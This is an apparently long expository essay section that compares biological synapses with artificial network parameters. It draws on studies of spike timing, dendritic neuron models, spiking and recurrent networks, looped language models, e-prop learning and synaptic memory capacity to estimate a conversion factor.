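Neurons can time their spikes precisely under some conditions. Al Mubasher and Awad cite recordings in which cortical neurons reliably repeated their spike times when experimenters repeated the stimulus. Maass notes that neurons in a dish usually fire with slightly different delays each time they receive the same current, and become more reliable only under certain conditions.

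Locating a sound is the clearest case of behaviour that depends on fine timing. A sound from one side reaches the nearer ear about half a millisecond before the other, and animals use this delay to tell where it came from. The cells that compare the arrival times are in the brainstem, though, and the cortex may not need such precision.

*Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* used the activity of units in ordinary networks trained on speech recognition to predict spikes in the auditory cortex of squirrel monkeys, counted in bins as short as 20 milliseconds. For some recordings, the networks accounted for nearly all the variation that a model could explain. Ordinary units can therefore reproduce much of what these neurons signal at that resolution, where the timing of one spike within 100 milliseconds carries up to 2.3 bits. The 20-millisecond counts discard any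 finer timing, so the study cannot rule out a millisecond code. It also doesn't show how much worse an animal would behave if its cortical spikes moved by a few milliseconds.

### Maass's theorems

Maass also asked how many ordinary units it takes to do what one spiking neuron can do. He assumed that his neurons can code a number as the time of a single spike, that they haven't fired recently, and that every connection can have its own delay. Most of his proofs leave out noise, but he shows that the single neurons described here tolerate small timing errors.

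Suppose a neuron receives input from 1,000 pairs of senders, x1 with y1, x2 with y2 and so on, and has to fire if both members of any pair are active. One spiking neuron can do this if the delays make the spikes of each pair arrive together and keep different pairs apart in time. With a threshold of 1.5 times the effect of one spike, only a complete pair can make it fire.

A network of simple threshold units, which output 1 or 0, needs about 100 of them. The y senders can be on or off in 2^1000 ways, and each way requires a different response to the x senders. Each unit multiplies the number of responses that the network can produce by at most 1,001, so the number of units, s, must satisfy

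1,001^s ≥ 2^1000

which gives s ≥ 1,000 / log₂(1,001), or about 100.

The gap is larger for a neuron with 10,000 synapses that has to detect coinciding spikes. In Maass's version of this task, the neuron must fire when six spikes arrive at once at two groups of three neighbouring synapses, and stay silent when no more than three arrive within a short interval. An ordinary network that receives the 10,000 spike times as numbers needs at least 1,663 units between input and output to do the same.

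Maass compared numbers of units, so his result does not mean that a synapse is worth a thousand parameters. His neuron can do the task with equal weights on all its synapses, so there is nothing to learn. The result also depends on how the ordinary network receives its input. If it received the spikes one time step at a time, a single threshold unit with 10,000 equal weights would be enough, since it would only need to detect at each step whether more than four or five inputs were active. The spiking neuron's advantage comes from using the same synapses at every moment, which an ordinary unit can also do.

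Maass shows that a simple spiking neuron with n adjustable delays can sort on the order of n × log(n) patterns in every possible way, compared with about n for a neuron with n adjustable weights. If learning in the brain tunes delays as well as strengths, each synapse has two adjustable numbers and could be worth more than one parameter. Maass says researchers often assume such tuning, but he does not show that it happens.

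Spikes can also be a handicap. Three threshold units can check whether x1 + x2 = x3, but no number of spiking neurons can do so when the values arrive as spike times and each spike's effect switches on and off abruptly. If the effects rise and fall gradually, a small fixed number of spiking neurons can replace any threshold unit. *Indisputable facts when implementing spiking neuron networks* (2009) summarises a more general result by Maass, that a spiking network can imitate any ordinary network as closely as desired with insignificantly more neurons, even with noise. In theory, then, spiking neurons are at least as capable as ordinary units, and far more capable on some tasks.

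### Dendrites and the seven-layer neuron

The integrate-and-fire model simply adds up its inputs, but dendrites don't. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel found in 2003 that they needed a two-layer network to predict a pyramidal neuron's output, with one layer for the dendrites and the other for the cell body. More recent experiments found calcium spikes in dendrites that are largest for inputs just at their threshold and weaker for stronger inputs. A dendrite like this can compute XOR, which means responding to either of two inputs alone but not to both together.

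A single ordinary unit can't compute XOR, because two inputs that each raise its total raise it further together. The usual solution adds two units in between, which brings the number of weights to six, whereas a dendrite needs only two synapses. But an ordinary unit could also compute XOR with two weights if its fixed function rose and then fell, as the dendrite's response does. The extra weights therefore make up for a difference in how the two kinds of unit respond to their total input.

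Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to measure the complexity of a whole neuron. They fed random spikes to a detailed simulation of a rat's layer 5 pyramidal cell, then trained artificial networks to predict the cell's voltage and spikes from the same input, millisecond by millisecond. The figures here come from the preprint, and the final version appeared in *Neuron* in 2021.

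A network needed only one hidden unit to imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron, but seven layers of 128 channels each, or 896 units in all, to imitate the pyramidal cell. The larger network explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, it rated a spike as more likely in the one with the spike 99.1% of the time.

Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which pass more current when the voltage around them is already high. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on its neighbours, and it lasts for tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulation and increased the input so that the cell still fired about once a second, a single hidden layer of 128 units predicted its output equally well. Four hidden units were enough to predict a single branch with nine NMDA synapses.

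St Jules (2021) concluded in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron* that people who ignore this result probably underestimate animal brains relative to artificial networks. The correction could be very large. According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, the seven-layer network has 9.2 million parameters. The simulated cell had 1,278 input channels, so each channel would correspond to about 7,200 parameters. At that rate, 100 trillion synapses would correspond to 720,000 trillion parameters.

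### Imitating a neuron and doing its job

That figure depends mostly on the type of network used to imitate the neuron. For example, the integrate-and-fire neuron had 100 synapses, and the network that copied it had a separate weight for each synapse at each of the previous 80 milliseconds, or 8,000 weights. Counting parameters would therefore make each synapse worth 80. But the weights followed the same fading curve for every synapse, so 100 strengths and a time constant would have described nearly all of them.

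Beniaguev and colleagues call their measure an upper bound for this reason, and later work has lowered it a lot. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) built some of a neuron's features into a model. It has internal memory values that fade at different speeds and a small network that combines the inputs. One version first adds up neighbouring inputs, as a dendritic branch might. All the models in the table reach roughly the accuracy that Beniaguev and colleagues treated as good enough.

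| Model of the same simulated cell | Parameters | Per input channel |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | 9,200,000 | 7,200 |
| LSTM, an older type of recurrent network | 266,000 | 208 |
| Leaky memory neuron | 53,000 | 41 |
| Leaky memory neuron with branches | 8,104 | 6.3 |
| Smaller version with branches | 5,329 | 4.2 |

Better design therefore cut the estimate by a factor of more than a thousand in three years. Even four to six parameters per synapse is probably too high, because each channel stands for several synapses. Beniaguev and colleagues estimated that the heaviest input to their cell was equivalent to input from about 10,000 synapses. The smallest model in the table has 45 branches with 65 inputs each, so about 2,900 of its parameters are input weights. About 2,400 more describe how the branches combine and the cell's memory. If each of the 10,000 synapses had its own weight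 and the other 2,400 parameters stayed the same, the total would be about 12,400, or 1.2 per synapse.

A network might not need the extra 0.2. Beniaguev and colleagues propose that only the input layer changes as an animal learns, while the deeper layers stay fixed because they describe the cell's shape and its receptors. A network could then store one copy of the fixed part for all neurons of the same type, just as it uses one activation function for all its units. Sharing a copy would fail if each neuron also learned how to combine its own branches. Spieler and colleagues think their model's learning probably relies on changes beyond the synapses, and note that neuroscientists still debate how common such changes are.

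A more basic objection is that a neuron's job may not require every detail of its response. Copying every voltage in an old radio takes far more calculation than playing the same broadcast. Spieler and colleagues point out that no real neuron has the task of matching another neuron's input and output. The inputs were also random, so the networks had to copy the cell's responses to patterns that may never occur in an animal. The Hebrew University's brain centre says in ELSC's *In the Spotlight* that future work will have to determine which of these abilities the brain uses.

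Some details of a neuron's activity seem to matter, since the mice in Francioni and colleagues' study learned poorly without normal activity in their neurons' upper dendrites. But that doesn't show that an animal needs the millisecond detail that Beniaguev and colleagues trained their networks to reproduce.

### Complicated units on a fixed budget

A better test than imitation is to compare how much networks of simple and complicated units learn when they have the same number of parameters. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) built networks of leaky memory neurons and separately varied the number of neurons, the number of connections to each neuron, and the number of parameters inside each neuron. The networks had to add two spoken digits, encoded as spikes, or predict the next character in Wikipedia text.

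Increasing any of the three improved the results. For a fixed budget, networks of neurons with intermediate complexity did best, and performance dropped steeply if the neurons were very simple or very few. When the budget for the text task quadrupled, the best design went from 512 neurons with 15 memory values each to 1,024 neurons with 25. The paper's explanation is that one neuron eventually gains little from more parameters, while many simple neurons tend to repeat each other's signals.

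This supports a value of k above 1. A well-designed network has some of its parameters inside its neurons, and a count of the brain's synapses omits those. If half the parameters in the best network were inside the neurons, k would be 2. The experiment shows only that a middle level of neuron complexity is best within one family of models. It does not show that these networks beat ordinary ones of the same size, and language models made of very simple units remain the most successful.

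### Networks that spike

Engineers have also trained networks whose units send spikes, but backpropagation doesn't work on them directly. A spike is all or nothing, so a small change in a neuron's voltage usually changes nothing, and the slope is zero. At the threshold itself, the output jumps and the slope is infinite. Most large spiking networks get around this with a *surrogate gradient*. The program uses real spikes to run the network but pretends during learning that the jump was smooth. In a method called SuperSpike, the pretend slope is

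slope = 1 / (1 + β × |V − threshold|)²

where β sets how quickly it falls away from the threshold. With β = 10 and a threshold of 1, a neuron at 0.9 has a slope of 0.25, and one at 0.5 has a slope of about 0.03. Neurons that nearly fired therefore learn the most.

The next table shows results from *QKFormer* (2024), which presents a spiking version of a Transformer. All four networks learned to classify ImageNet photographs.

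| Network | Signals | Parameters | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| QKFormer | Spikes | 65 million | 85.65% |
| Spikformer | Spikes | 66 million | 74.81% |
| Swin Transformer | Graded numbers | 88 million | 84.5% |
| ViT | Graded numbers | 86 million | 77.9% |

QKFormer made slightly fewer mistakes than Swin with about a quarter fewer parameters. If the scaling exponent of 0.35 from the two ResNets applies here, Swin would need about 110 million parameters to match QKFormer, so each QKFormer parameter would be worth about 1.7 of Swin's. The same calculation for Spikformer gives 0.33. QKFormer and Spikformer both use spikes and are almost the same size, so the difference comes from their design. QKFormer processes a picture in stages, from fine detail to coarse, as Swin does. Swin and ViT date from 2021 and 2020, and ordinary networks have improved since then.

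Spiking image networks probably gain little from spike timing. They typically process a still picture for a few time steps, often four, and count the spikes. A count from 0 to 4 has five possible values, or about 2.3 bits, so the spikes work roughly like low-precision numbers. A fairer test of timing is Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues' spoken-digit task, whose input consists of spikes. A network of integrate-and-fire neurons with 51,000 parameters did poorly at every time resolution they tried, and its training became unstable on long recordings. Their branched memory neuron solved the task with 67,000 parameters, so slowly fading memory seems to have mattered more than spikes.

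Engineers can also convert a trained language model so that its units send spikes. This can save energy, but the converted model has the same number of weights, so the conversion is not evidence that a smaller spiking model could do as well.

Networks that learn only from spike timing are much weaker. Even on handwritten digits, an easy task, the best one in Al Mubasher and Awad's survey makes several times as many mistakes as the best networks trained with backpropagation. The gap comes more from the learning rule than from the spikes, since spiking networks trained with surrogate gradients do far better. So far, the clearest benefit of spikes is lower energy use. *QKFormer* estimates that its network uses about half as much energy per picture as Swin. The network has only slightly fewer parameters, and that saving may come from its design rather than from spikes.

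### A modest increase in k

For spikes alone, the image networks suggest a factor between about 0.3 and 1.7, centered near 1. Dendrites raise the factor. The smallest model of the pyramidal cell suggests about 1.2 parameters per synapse, or four to six if each input channel counts as one synapse. A reasonable range for spikes and dendrites together is 0.5 to 5, with a best guess a little above 1. Higher values would require brains to rely heavily on millisecond timing or to learn separately how each dendrite combines its inputs. Unreliable synapses make reliance on millisecond timing less likely. If the learning rule and noise together put k at about a twelfth, a factor of 1.2 raises it only to a tenth.

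The factor for compute could be much larger. Even the smallest model of the pyramidal cell does about 5,000 multiplications for each simulated millisecond, or 5 million a second. If 10,000 synapses each receive one spike a second, that comes to about 500 multiplications per spike received, compared with one in the simplest estimate. The number a network would need depends on whether the brain uses the fine detail of the cell's response or only its firing rate.

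## What does recurrence do to the number of connections needed?

A brain can use the same synapse again a moment later, although it cannot copy a weight from one synapse to another. Neurons in the cortex exchange spikes with their neighbours, and most visual areas that send signals to a higher area also receive signals from it. Neuroscientists call this recurrence. A *feedforward* network passes each input through every weight once, so it may need more weights to do the same work. Recurrence should therefore raise k.

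### Trading time for connections

Suppose a person takes half a second to make a decision, and a signal takes about 10 milliseconds to get from one neuron to the next. The signal then has time for 50 steps in a row. If 1,000 neurons all connect to one another, they have a million synapses, and in 50 steps those synapses can do 50 million multiplications.

A feedforward network can do the same calculation if it has a separate layer for each step, which engineers call *unrolling* the loop. The unrolled network has 50 layers with a million weights each. If every layer has its own weights, the network has 50 million parameters, 50 times the number of synapses. If all the layers share one set of weights, it has a million parameters but still does 50 million multiplications.

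A factor of 50 is an upper limit, and probably far too high. As van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) point out in *Going in circles is the way forward*, recurrence saves connections only if the same operation is useful repeatedly. Their example is tracing an outline. A simple local rule determines whether two short edges belong together, and a network that applies this rule repeatedly can follow an outline of any shape. Without recurrence, it might need separate units for a huge number of possible outlines. But reusing the same weights helps little in a task whose steps have nothing in common.

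Neurons also fire too rarely to use each synapse 50 times in half a second. At 0.7 spikes per second, the average rate that Olin-Ammentorp assumed, a synapse receives about a third of a spike in that time. If spikes arrive at random, 70% of synapses receive none. Neurons involved in the task fire faster, but even at 20 spikes per second a neuron sends only ten in half a second.

### Pictures that take the brain longer

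Kar et al. (2019) looked for pictures that the brain needs extra steps to recognise. They showed 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object to 88 people and two monkeys. Each picture appeared for a tenth of a second, and the viewer then chose between two objects. AlexNet, a feedforward network with eight layers, did the same task. The researchers kept 266 "challenge" pictures, which the monkeys recognised much better than AlexNet did, and 149 "control" pictures, on which the monkeys and AlexNet did about equally well.

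They then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects. For every 10 milliseconds of activity, they trained a simple classifier to identify the object, and noted when it matched the monkeys' accuracy. This typically took 115 milliseconds for the control pictures and 145 for the challenge pictures. The neurons started responding to both kinds at the same time, so the delay arose after the signals reached them.

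AlexNet's units predicted 44% of the explainable variation in the neurons' activity between 90 and 110 milliseconds after the picture appeared, but less than 20% later. Feedforward networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late activity better, and so did a recurrent network with only four layers. That fits the idea that a few layers used repeatedly can replace many layers used once.

The delay alone doesn't show that loops caused it. Kar et al. therefore also tested the monkeys with a scrambled image after each picture, which is thought to interrupt recurrent processing but leave the first pass intact. When the pictures appeared only briefly, the scrambled image harmed recognition of the challenge pictures more than the control pictures. The difference vanished when the pictures were shown for 267 milliseconds. *Towards a more general understanding of the algorithmic utility of recurrent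 connections* describes more direct evidence from a later experiment, in which Kar and DiCarlo inactivated part of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, which lies outside the visual pathway. The monkeys got much worse at pictures that the temporal cortex solves late and hardly worse at those it solves early.

These results are good evidence that loops help the brain to see, but the loops run for only a few steps. Kar et al. cite an estimate of 10 to 15 milliseconds per stage of the visual pathway, so the extra 30 milliseconds amount to two or three steps.

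### Recurrent networks against feedforward ones

To measure how recurrence affects the number of parameters needed, researchers have to compare networks of the same size. Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, started with a small feedforward image network and added connections within each layer that fed the layer's activity back into itself at the next step. This increased the number of parameters from 11.0 million to 28.9 million. For comparison, they enlarged the original network in three other ways. They trained every network on ImageNet and on ecoset, an image set meant to be closer to what people see in daily life.

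| Network | Parameters | Correct on ImageNet | Correct on ecoset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original feedforward | 11.0 million | 58.4% | 64.3% |
| Larger patches of weights | 39.8 million | 56.5% | 62.8% |
| More units per layer | 40.0 million | 60.3% | 66.5% |
| More layers | 28.9 million | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Recurrent | 28.9 million | 64.4% | 70.0% |

The recurrent network did slightly better than every feedforward network in the table. Adding layers to the original network cut the ImageNet error from 41.6% to 37.3%, which gives a scaling exponent of about 0.11. At that rate, a feedforward network would need about 1.5 times as many parameters to match the recurrent one. With the exponent of 0.35 from the two ResNets, it would need only about 1.1 times as many.

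Spoerer and colleagues also unrolled the recurrent network and gave every step its own weights. The unrolled network had 212.7 million parameters, more than seven times as many as the recurrent one, but was only slightly more accurate.

The recurrent network's advantage disappeared at equal compute. It could stop as soon as it was confident enough, which saved steps on easy pictures. When the required confidence was set so that it used as many operations on average as a feedforward network, the two were about equally accurate. When it ran for a fixed number of steps on every picture, it was somewhat less accurate than the feedforward network.

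The type of loop also matters. Nayebi, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *Goal-Driven Recurrent Neural Network Models of the Ventral Visual Stream*, added standard recurrent circuits to a six-layer image network. Running these circuits for more than the fewest steps needed to use every connection once did not improve performance substantially, so most of the gain came from the extra weights, not from looping. An automated search through thousands of designs found a better circuit, and a typical network from that search nearly matched ResNet-34 on ImageNet with about 75% of its parameters and little more than half its layers. On that comparison, each weight in the recurrent network replaces about 1.3 weights in ResNet-34.

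Nayebi and colleagues also tested which networks best predicted neural activity in monkeys. The best were accurate networks with few units, and the number of parameters mattered less. If the visual cortex is also under pressure to be accurate with few neurons, its loops may exist mainly to save neurons, and the saving in synapses could be a side effect.

*Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025) found no clear advantage for recurrence in 15 networks with between 4.5 million and 110 million parameters. The networks were tested on pictures that had been partly hidden, cluttered or scrambled, the conditions in which recurrence ought to help most. Larger networks were more accurate, but after allowing for size, recurrent and feedforward networks differed by only about 1.3 percentage points, which was not statistically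 significant. This result makes a large effect unlikely, but it doesn't contradict Spoerer and colleagues, whose recurrent network gained 1.7 points, because 15 networks are too few to detect such a small effect reliably.

### Looped language models

A Transformer normally has a stack of layers, each with its own weights. In a *looped* Transformer, the signal goes through the same block of layers several times. Engineers are interested in these models partly because looping allows more computation on a hard problem without more weights.

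The most useful measurement for estimating k comes from Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis's *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026). They trained 116 language models that each did 20 layers' worth of computation. The first two and last two layers were each used once. The 16 in between were either 16 different layers, 8 layers used twice, 4 layers used four times or 2 layers used eight times. At the same width, all four designs need about the same number of operations per token, but the three looped designs have about 61%, 41% and 31% as many parameters as the unlooped one.

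They then fitted a scaling law in which the loss depends on the amount of training data and on

effective parameters = weights used once + r^φ × looped weights

where r is the number of times the signal goes through the loop and φ measures how much each repetition is worth. If φ were 1, using a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks. If φ were 0, repetition would add nothing. The fitted value was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

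| Uses of each looped weight | Ordinary weights it replaces |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 2.6 |
| 50 (far beyond the tested range) | 6.0 |

In one of their examples, a looped model with 410 million parameters does as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion. Looping saved about 30% of the parameters but took about 70% more compute. When the researchers gave both kinds of model the same compute, the looped models had higher losses at all six budgets, and the gap grew with the number of loops. When they trained one pair of models with 20 times the largest of those budgets, the looped model, which used its block four times, was still behind by about the same amount.

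φ depends on the network's design. Changing how activity passes from one loop to the next raised φ to 0.65, which means that a weight used eight times would replace about 3.9 ordinary weights. Schwethelm and colleagues did not make the same change to the ordinary network, which might also have improved.

Other work on looped models supports this trade-off. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) held the number of parameters fixed and found that the best use of extra training compute was to increase the loops and the data together. Running more loops after training also helped, but the gains levelled off. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) contrasts looping with a mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only some of the network's weights. Looping improves a network by adding compute but no parameters, whereas a mixture of experts does the reverse. The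 cortex seems to do both, since its connections form loops and few of its neurons are active at a time. This sparse activity means that some of its synapses are there to save energy, which partly offsets the reduction in synapses from looping.

Researchers have also trained looped language models with about 3 billion parameters, including Ouro and Geiping and colleagues' Huginn. According to Schwethelm and colleagues, these often match much larger ordinary models on practical tests, but looping multiplies the training compute. Other comparisons at equal compute have found that looped models are worse at predicting text and recalling facts but as good or better on reasoning tests. Schwethelm and colleagues saw no consistent difference in reasoning at the sizes they trained.

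The largest reductions in connections come from recursive reasoning models, which refine an answer by running it through a very small network many times. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that two 2025 models, one by Wang and colleagues and one by Jolicoeur-Martineau, matched the leading models of the time on certain reasoning tasks with far fewer parameters and far less training compute. Those tasks can be solved by repeating one small operation many times. A general language model also has to store many facts, and reusing the same weights doesn't add facts to them. The success of tiny models on reasoning tasks is therefore weak evidence about how many connections a whole brain needs.

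The same paper describes a 2026 study in which looped Transformers reached a lower loss than ordinary ones with the same number of parameters and the same amount of data. That study did not establish an advantage when engineers choose both model size and the amount of data to suit a given amount of compute. The paper also mentions a looped mixture of experts whose gains in compute efficiency grow with scale, but the data and the design are proprietary. Every synapse in a brain takes up space and uses energy even when idle, while a company can store more weights fairly cheaply compared with the cost of training. A brain may therefore loop more than an engineer's network would, without being better at learning.

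### Does a model that writes out its reasoning already loop?

A language model writes one token, adds it to the text and goes through all its weights again to choose the next. A model with 20 layers that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning uses each weight 1,000 times and does 20,000 layer steps in a row. A chain of neurons would take more than three minutes to do 20,000 steps at 10 milliseconds each. Al Mubasher and Awad therefore group Transformers that are generating text with networks whose calculations can be read as recurrent.

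This objection is largely right. Loops aren't an advantage that only the brain has when it is compared with a reasoning model, but the two kinds of loop differ in what they carry. When a recurrent layer feeds back into itself, all its activity is available at the next step. When a language model starts on a new token, only the token it has just generated passes from its last layer back to its first. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as in Schwethelm and colleagues' models, that is at most 15 bits. The model can also look up stored activity from earlier tokens, but each layer can look up only what reached that same layer, so a conclusion in a late layer can't directly affect an early one. Looped Transformers remove this limit, and their modest φ suggests that it doesn't hurt ordinary models much.

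The size of the correction therefore depends on the comparison. Scaling laws for language models usually describe how well the model predicts each token in one pass, so loops still raise k in that case. For a task that a model can work through in writing, the factor is close to 1.

### Learning from what happened several steps ago

A brain gains from loops only if it can train them. In a loop, a mistake may come from something a neuron did many steps earlier, which makes credit assignment harder. Engineers handle this with *backpropagation through time*, which unrolls the loop and applies ordinary backpropagation to the unrolled network.

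Suppose neuron A connects to neuron B with a weight of 1, and B keeps half of its activity from one step to the next. A's activity is 2 at the first step and zero afterwards, so B's activity is 2, then 1, then 0.5. If the right answer at the third step is 1, the shortfall is 0.5. The program starts at the third step, where B's error term is 0.5, and works backwards. Only half of any change in B survives each step, so the error term is 0.25 at the second step and 0.125 at the first. A was active only at the first step, so the weight rises by

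step size × 2 × 0.125 = step size × 0.25

To do this, the program has to record every neuron's activity at every step, wait until the end, and then go through the record in reverse. For the cortex's 16 billion neurons and a half-second decision of 50 steps, the record would hold 800 billion values. Neuroscientists know of no mechanism that could store such a record and replay it backwards to every synapse with the right error attached. The weight transport problem would also remain.

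Each synapse can get the same answer without going backwards by keeping a running value that rises with the sender's activity and fades at the same rate as the receiver's activity. In the example, this value is 2 after the first step, 1 after the second and 0.5 after the third. When the error of 0.5 arrives, the synapse multiplies it by the current value and gets 0.25, as before.

The method called *e-prop*, which Bellec, Maass and colleagues published in 2020, uses this idea to train recurrent networks of spiking neurons. The running value is an eligibility trace, like the fading chemical marks in three-factor rules. In place of one shared reward signal, each neuron receives its own mixture of the errors at the output, through fixed weights. The rule is

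change = step size × sum over time of (neuron's error signal × synapse's trace)

The trace includes only the effect that stays inside the receiving neuron. Suppose B also excites a neuron D, which copies B's activity one step later and sends it back to B through a weight of −0.5. D's activity at the second step is 2, so at the third step B gets −1 from D and ends at −0.5 instead of 0.5. A larger weight from A to B would now push B's final activity further down. The trace is still 0.5, so e-prop raises the weight and increases the error. Tracking every such indirect effect would require a separate value for each synapse's effect on each neuron. A network of 1,000 fully connected neurons would need a billion of these values, whereas e-prop keeps about a million.

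Despite this, Bellec and colleagues reported that e-prop came close to backpropagation through time on speech recognition, and that a reward-driven version learned to play simple video games, though their networks were small by current standards. Al Mubasher and Awad find in their survey that the largest recurrent networks still rely on backpropagation through time or closely related methods.

Looped language models give a rough idea of how much imperfect credit through time reduces the benefit of reusing weights. Schwethelm and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with a common shortcut that sends the error signal back through only the last half of the loops. This saved about 30% of the compute per token, which allowed training on more text, and the loss went down. But φ fell from 0.45 to 0.38, so a weight used eight times was worth 2.2 ordinary weights instead of 2.6. Unlike e-prop,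 the shortcut still delivers exact errors to the later loops, so a brain might lose more of the benefit than this.

A factor between 1 and 3 seems reasonable for loops as a whole, compared with a network that uses each weight once per token or picture. Results from the image networks suggest 1 to 1.5, and the language models' formula gives about 2.9 if each synapse is used ten times. Few synapses are likely to be used that often, and the brain's learning rule probably loses some of the benefit, so about 1.4 is a better guess than the middle of the range. That would raise the running estimate of k from about a tenth to about a seventh.

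## What does learning from one continuous life cost in synapses?

Nearly every network in the comparisons so far learned from shuffled examples, often going through them several times, and then stopped changing. A brain gets its experience in the order it happens, often has to learn from a single exposure, and keeps working while it learns. It must also retain what it learned years ago in synapses that are still changing. If this takes extra synapses, the brain's size is an overestimate of the size needed by a network that can stop learning.

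*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model after training to a person with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past but cannot form new long-term memories. The model can use the text it is given, but that text does not change its weights.

### How a network forgets

Suppose an artificial unit has two inputs and both its weights start at 0. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2. Gradient descent raises the two weights equally until each is 1. In task B, the first input is 1, the second is 0, and the right answer is 0. Training on B lowers the first weight to 0 and leaves the second unchanged because its input is 0. The unit now gets B right but answers 1 instead of 2 on task A.

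The two tasks are compatible, since weights of 0 and 2 solve both. Training the unit on A again moves its weights to 0.5 and 1.5. Another round of B changes them to 0 and 1.5, so the answer to A becomes 1.5. Each further round halves the remaining mistake. A network that keeps training on both tasks converges on the shared solution, while one trained on A only at the start loses part of what it learned.

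Researchers described this problem in 1989 and call it *catastrophic forgetting*. *Memory capacity of neural network models* (Fusi, 2021) gives a standard example with handwritten digits. A simple network that sees all ten digits in random order learns to classify nearly all of them correctly. If it instead learns 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, it classifies 8 and 9 well but performs close to chance on the rest.

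One way to keep new learning from damaging old learning is to add weights. If B had a separate unit, learning B could not damage A, but the network would be twice as large. Some methods from 2017 instead protect the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, which requires storing extra information about each weight. A brain could likewise support continual learning with more synapses or more complicated ones.

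### When each new memory overwrites older ones

Theorists have worked out how many synapses a brain would need if its synapses were simple. Suppose a synapse can only be weak or strong. Each new memory pushes every synapse towards one of the two states at random, and the synapse takes on that state with probability q. When it does, it loses whatever it stored before. *Storing and retrieving long-term memories* (2018) calls this the palimpsest property, after parchments on which new writing replaced the old.

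A new memory changes a share q of the synapses. After t more memories, the share that still holds the original one is q × (1 − q)^t, or about q × e^(−q × t). With N synapses, the signal grows in proportion to N and the random variation to √N, so

signal / noise = √N × q × e^(−q × t)

The memory is lost when this ratio falls to about 1. Solving for t gives the memory's lifetime, counted in later memories:

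lifetime = ln(q × √N) / q

*Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) derives the same formula and calls the result troubling. With 10^14 synapses and q = 0.1, a memory lasts until about 138 more have been stored. At one new memory a minute, that is less than two and a half hours. Ten times as many synapses would let it last for only 12 more memories. They make the signal about three times stronger relative to the noise, but the signal shrinks by about 10% with each new memory.

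Slower synapses keep memories much longer. Lifetime is longest at q = e/√N, or about 0.00000027 with 10^14 synapses. A memory then lasts while √N/e, or about 3.7 million, later memories are stored. But it starts out only 2.7 times as strong as the noise, compared with a million times for q = 0.1. Fusi notes that a memory this faint may come back when the original input returns exactly, but not when the input is degraded.

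The problem surfaced around 1990, when Fusi's colleague Daniel Amit led a project to build a memory network on an electronic chip. New memories replaced old ones so quickly that the chip could store almost nothing. In the popular models of the 1980s, capacity had grown in proportion to the number of synapses, but only because synaptic strengths could grow without limit. Amit and Fusi published an analysis of synapses with limits in 1994, and Fusi and Abbott extended it in 2007. They found that giving each synapse m levels of strength multiplies capacity by at most m². With 26 levels, the number Bartol and colleagues estimated for the rat hippocampus, the improvement is at most 676 times, and the lifetime still grows only with the logarithm of N.

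### Synapses with hidden variables

Synapses can store memories better if learning changes more than their strength. In the *cascade model* of Fusi, Drew and Abbott (2005), a synapse is still either weak or strong, but it also has a series of hidden states that are increasingly hard to leave. A strong synapse that gets another push to strengthen stays equally strong but becomes more resistant to weakening. New memories start out strong because many synapses are in states that change easily, and some memories last because other synapses are in resistant states. Both the initial strength and the lifetime of a memory grow with √N, where N is the number of synapses.

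Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, improved on this with a chain of hidden variables. They compare a synapse to a row of beakers joined by tubes:

1. The level of liquid in the first beaker is the synapse's strength. Strengthening adds liquid and weakening removes it.
2. Each beaker after that is twice as large as the one before it, and each tube is half as wide, so the later beakers fill and empty much more slowly.
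3. Liquid flows in both directions. A change spreads slowly down the chain, and the later beakers pull the first one back towards its long-term level when new memories disturb it.

In this model a memory fades in proportion to 1/√t, so 100 times as many new memories make it only ten times weaker. A memory stored at q = 0.1 shrinks about 22,000-fold after just 100 new memories. The signal is about √(N/t) times the noise, so the lifetime is roughly proportional to N. The full formula is N/log N, because a longer lifetime also needs a few more beakers. In a chain of m beakers, the slowest changes over about 2^(2m+1) memories, so 12 beakers cover about 34 million memories, or 64 years at one a minute.

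The next table uses the formulas without constant factors, so the lifetimes are only rough.

| Type of synapse | Lifetime grows with | Lifetime with 10^14 synapses | Synapses needed for ten times the lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, changes easily (q = 0.1) | log N | about 140 memories | 10^108 times as many |
| Two states, changes rarely | √N | about 4 million | 100 times as many |
| Two strengths with hidden states (cascade) | √N | about 10 million | 100 times as many |
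| Chain of hidden variables | N / log N | trillions | about 11 times as many |

An 80-year life contains about 42 million minutes. To keep one random memory from each minute, a brain would need about 13,000 trillion slowly changing two-state synapses, far more than it has. If each synapse instead had a chain of hidden variables, about 900 million would be enough. The kind of synapse therefore matters far more than uncertainty about the number of synapses. Benna and Fusi say their model could increase the brain's capacity almost ten million times over earlier models. Including the logarithmic factor in the model's capacity reduces that gain to less than a million times, but constant factors could change either figure.

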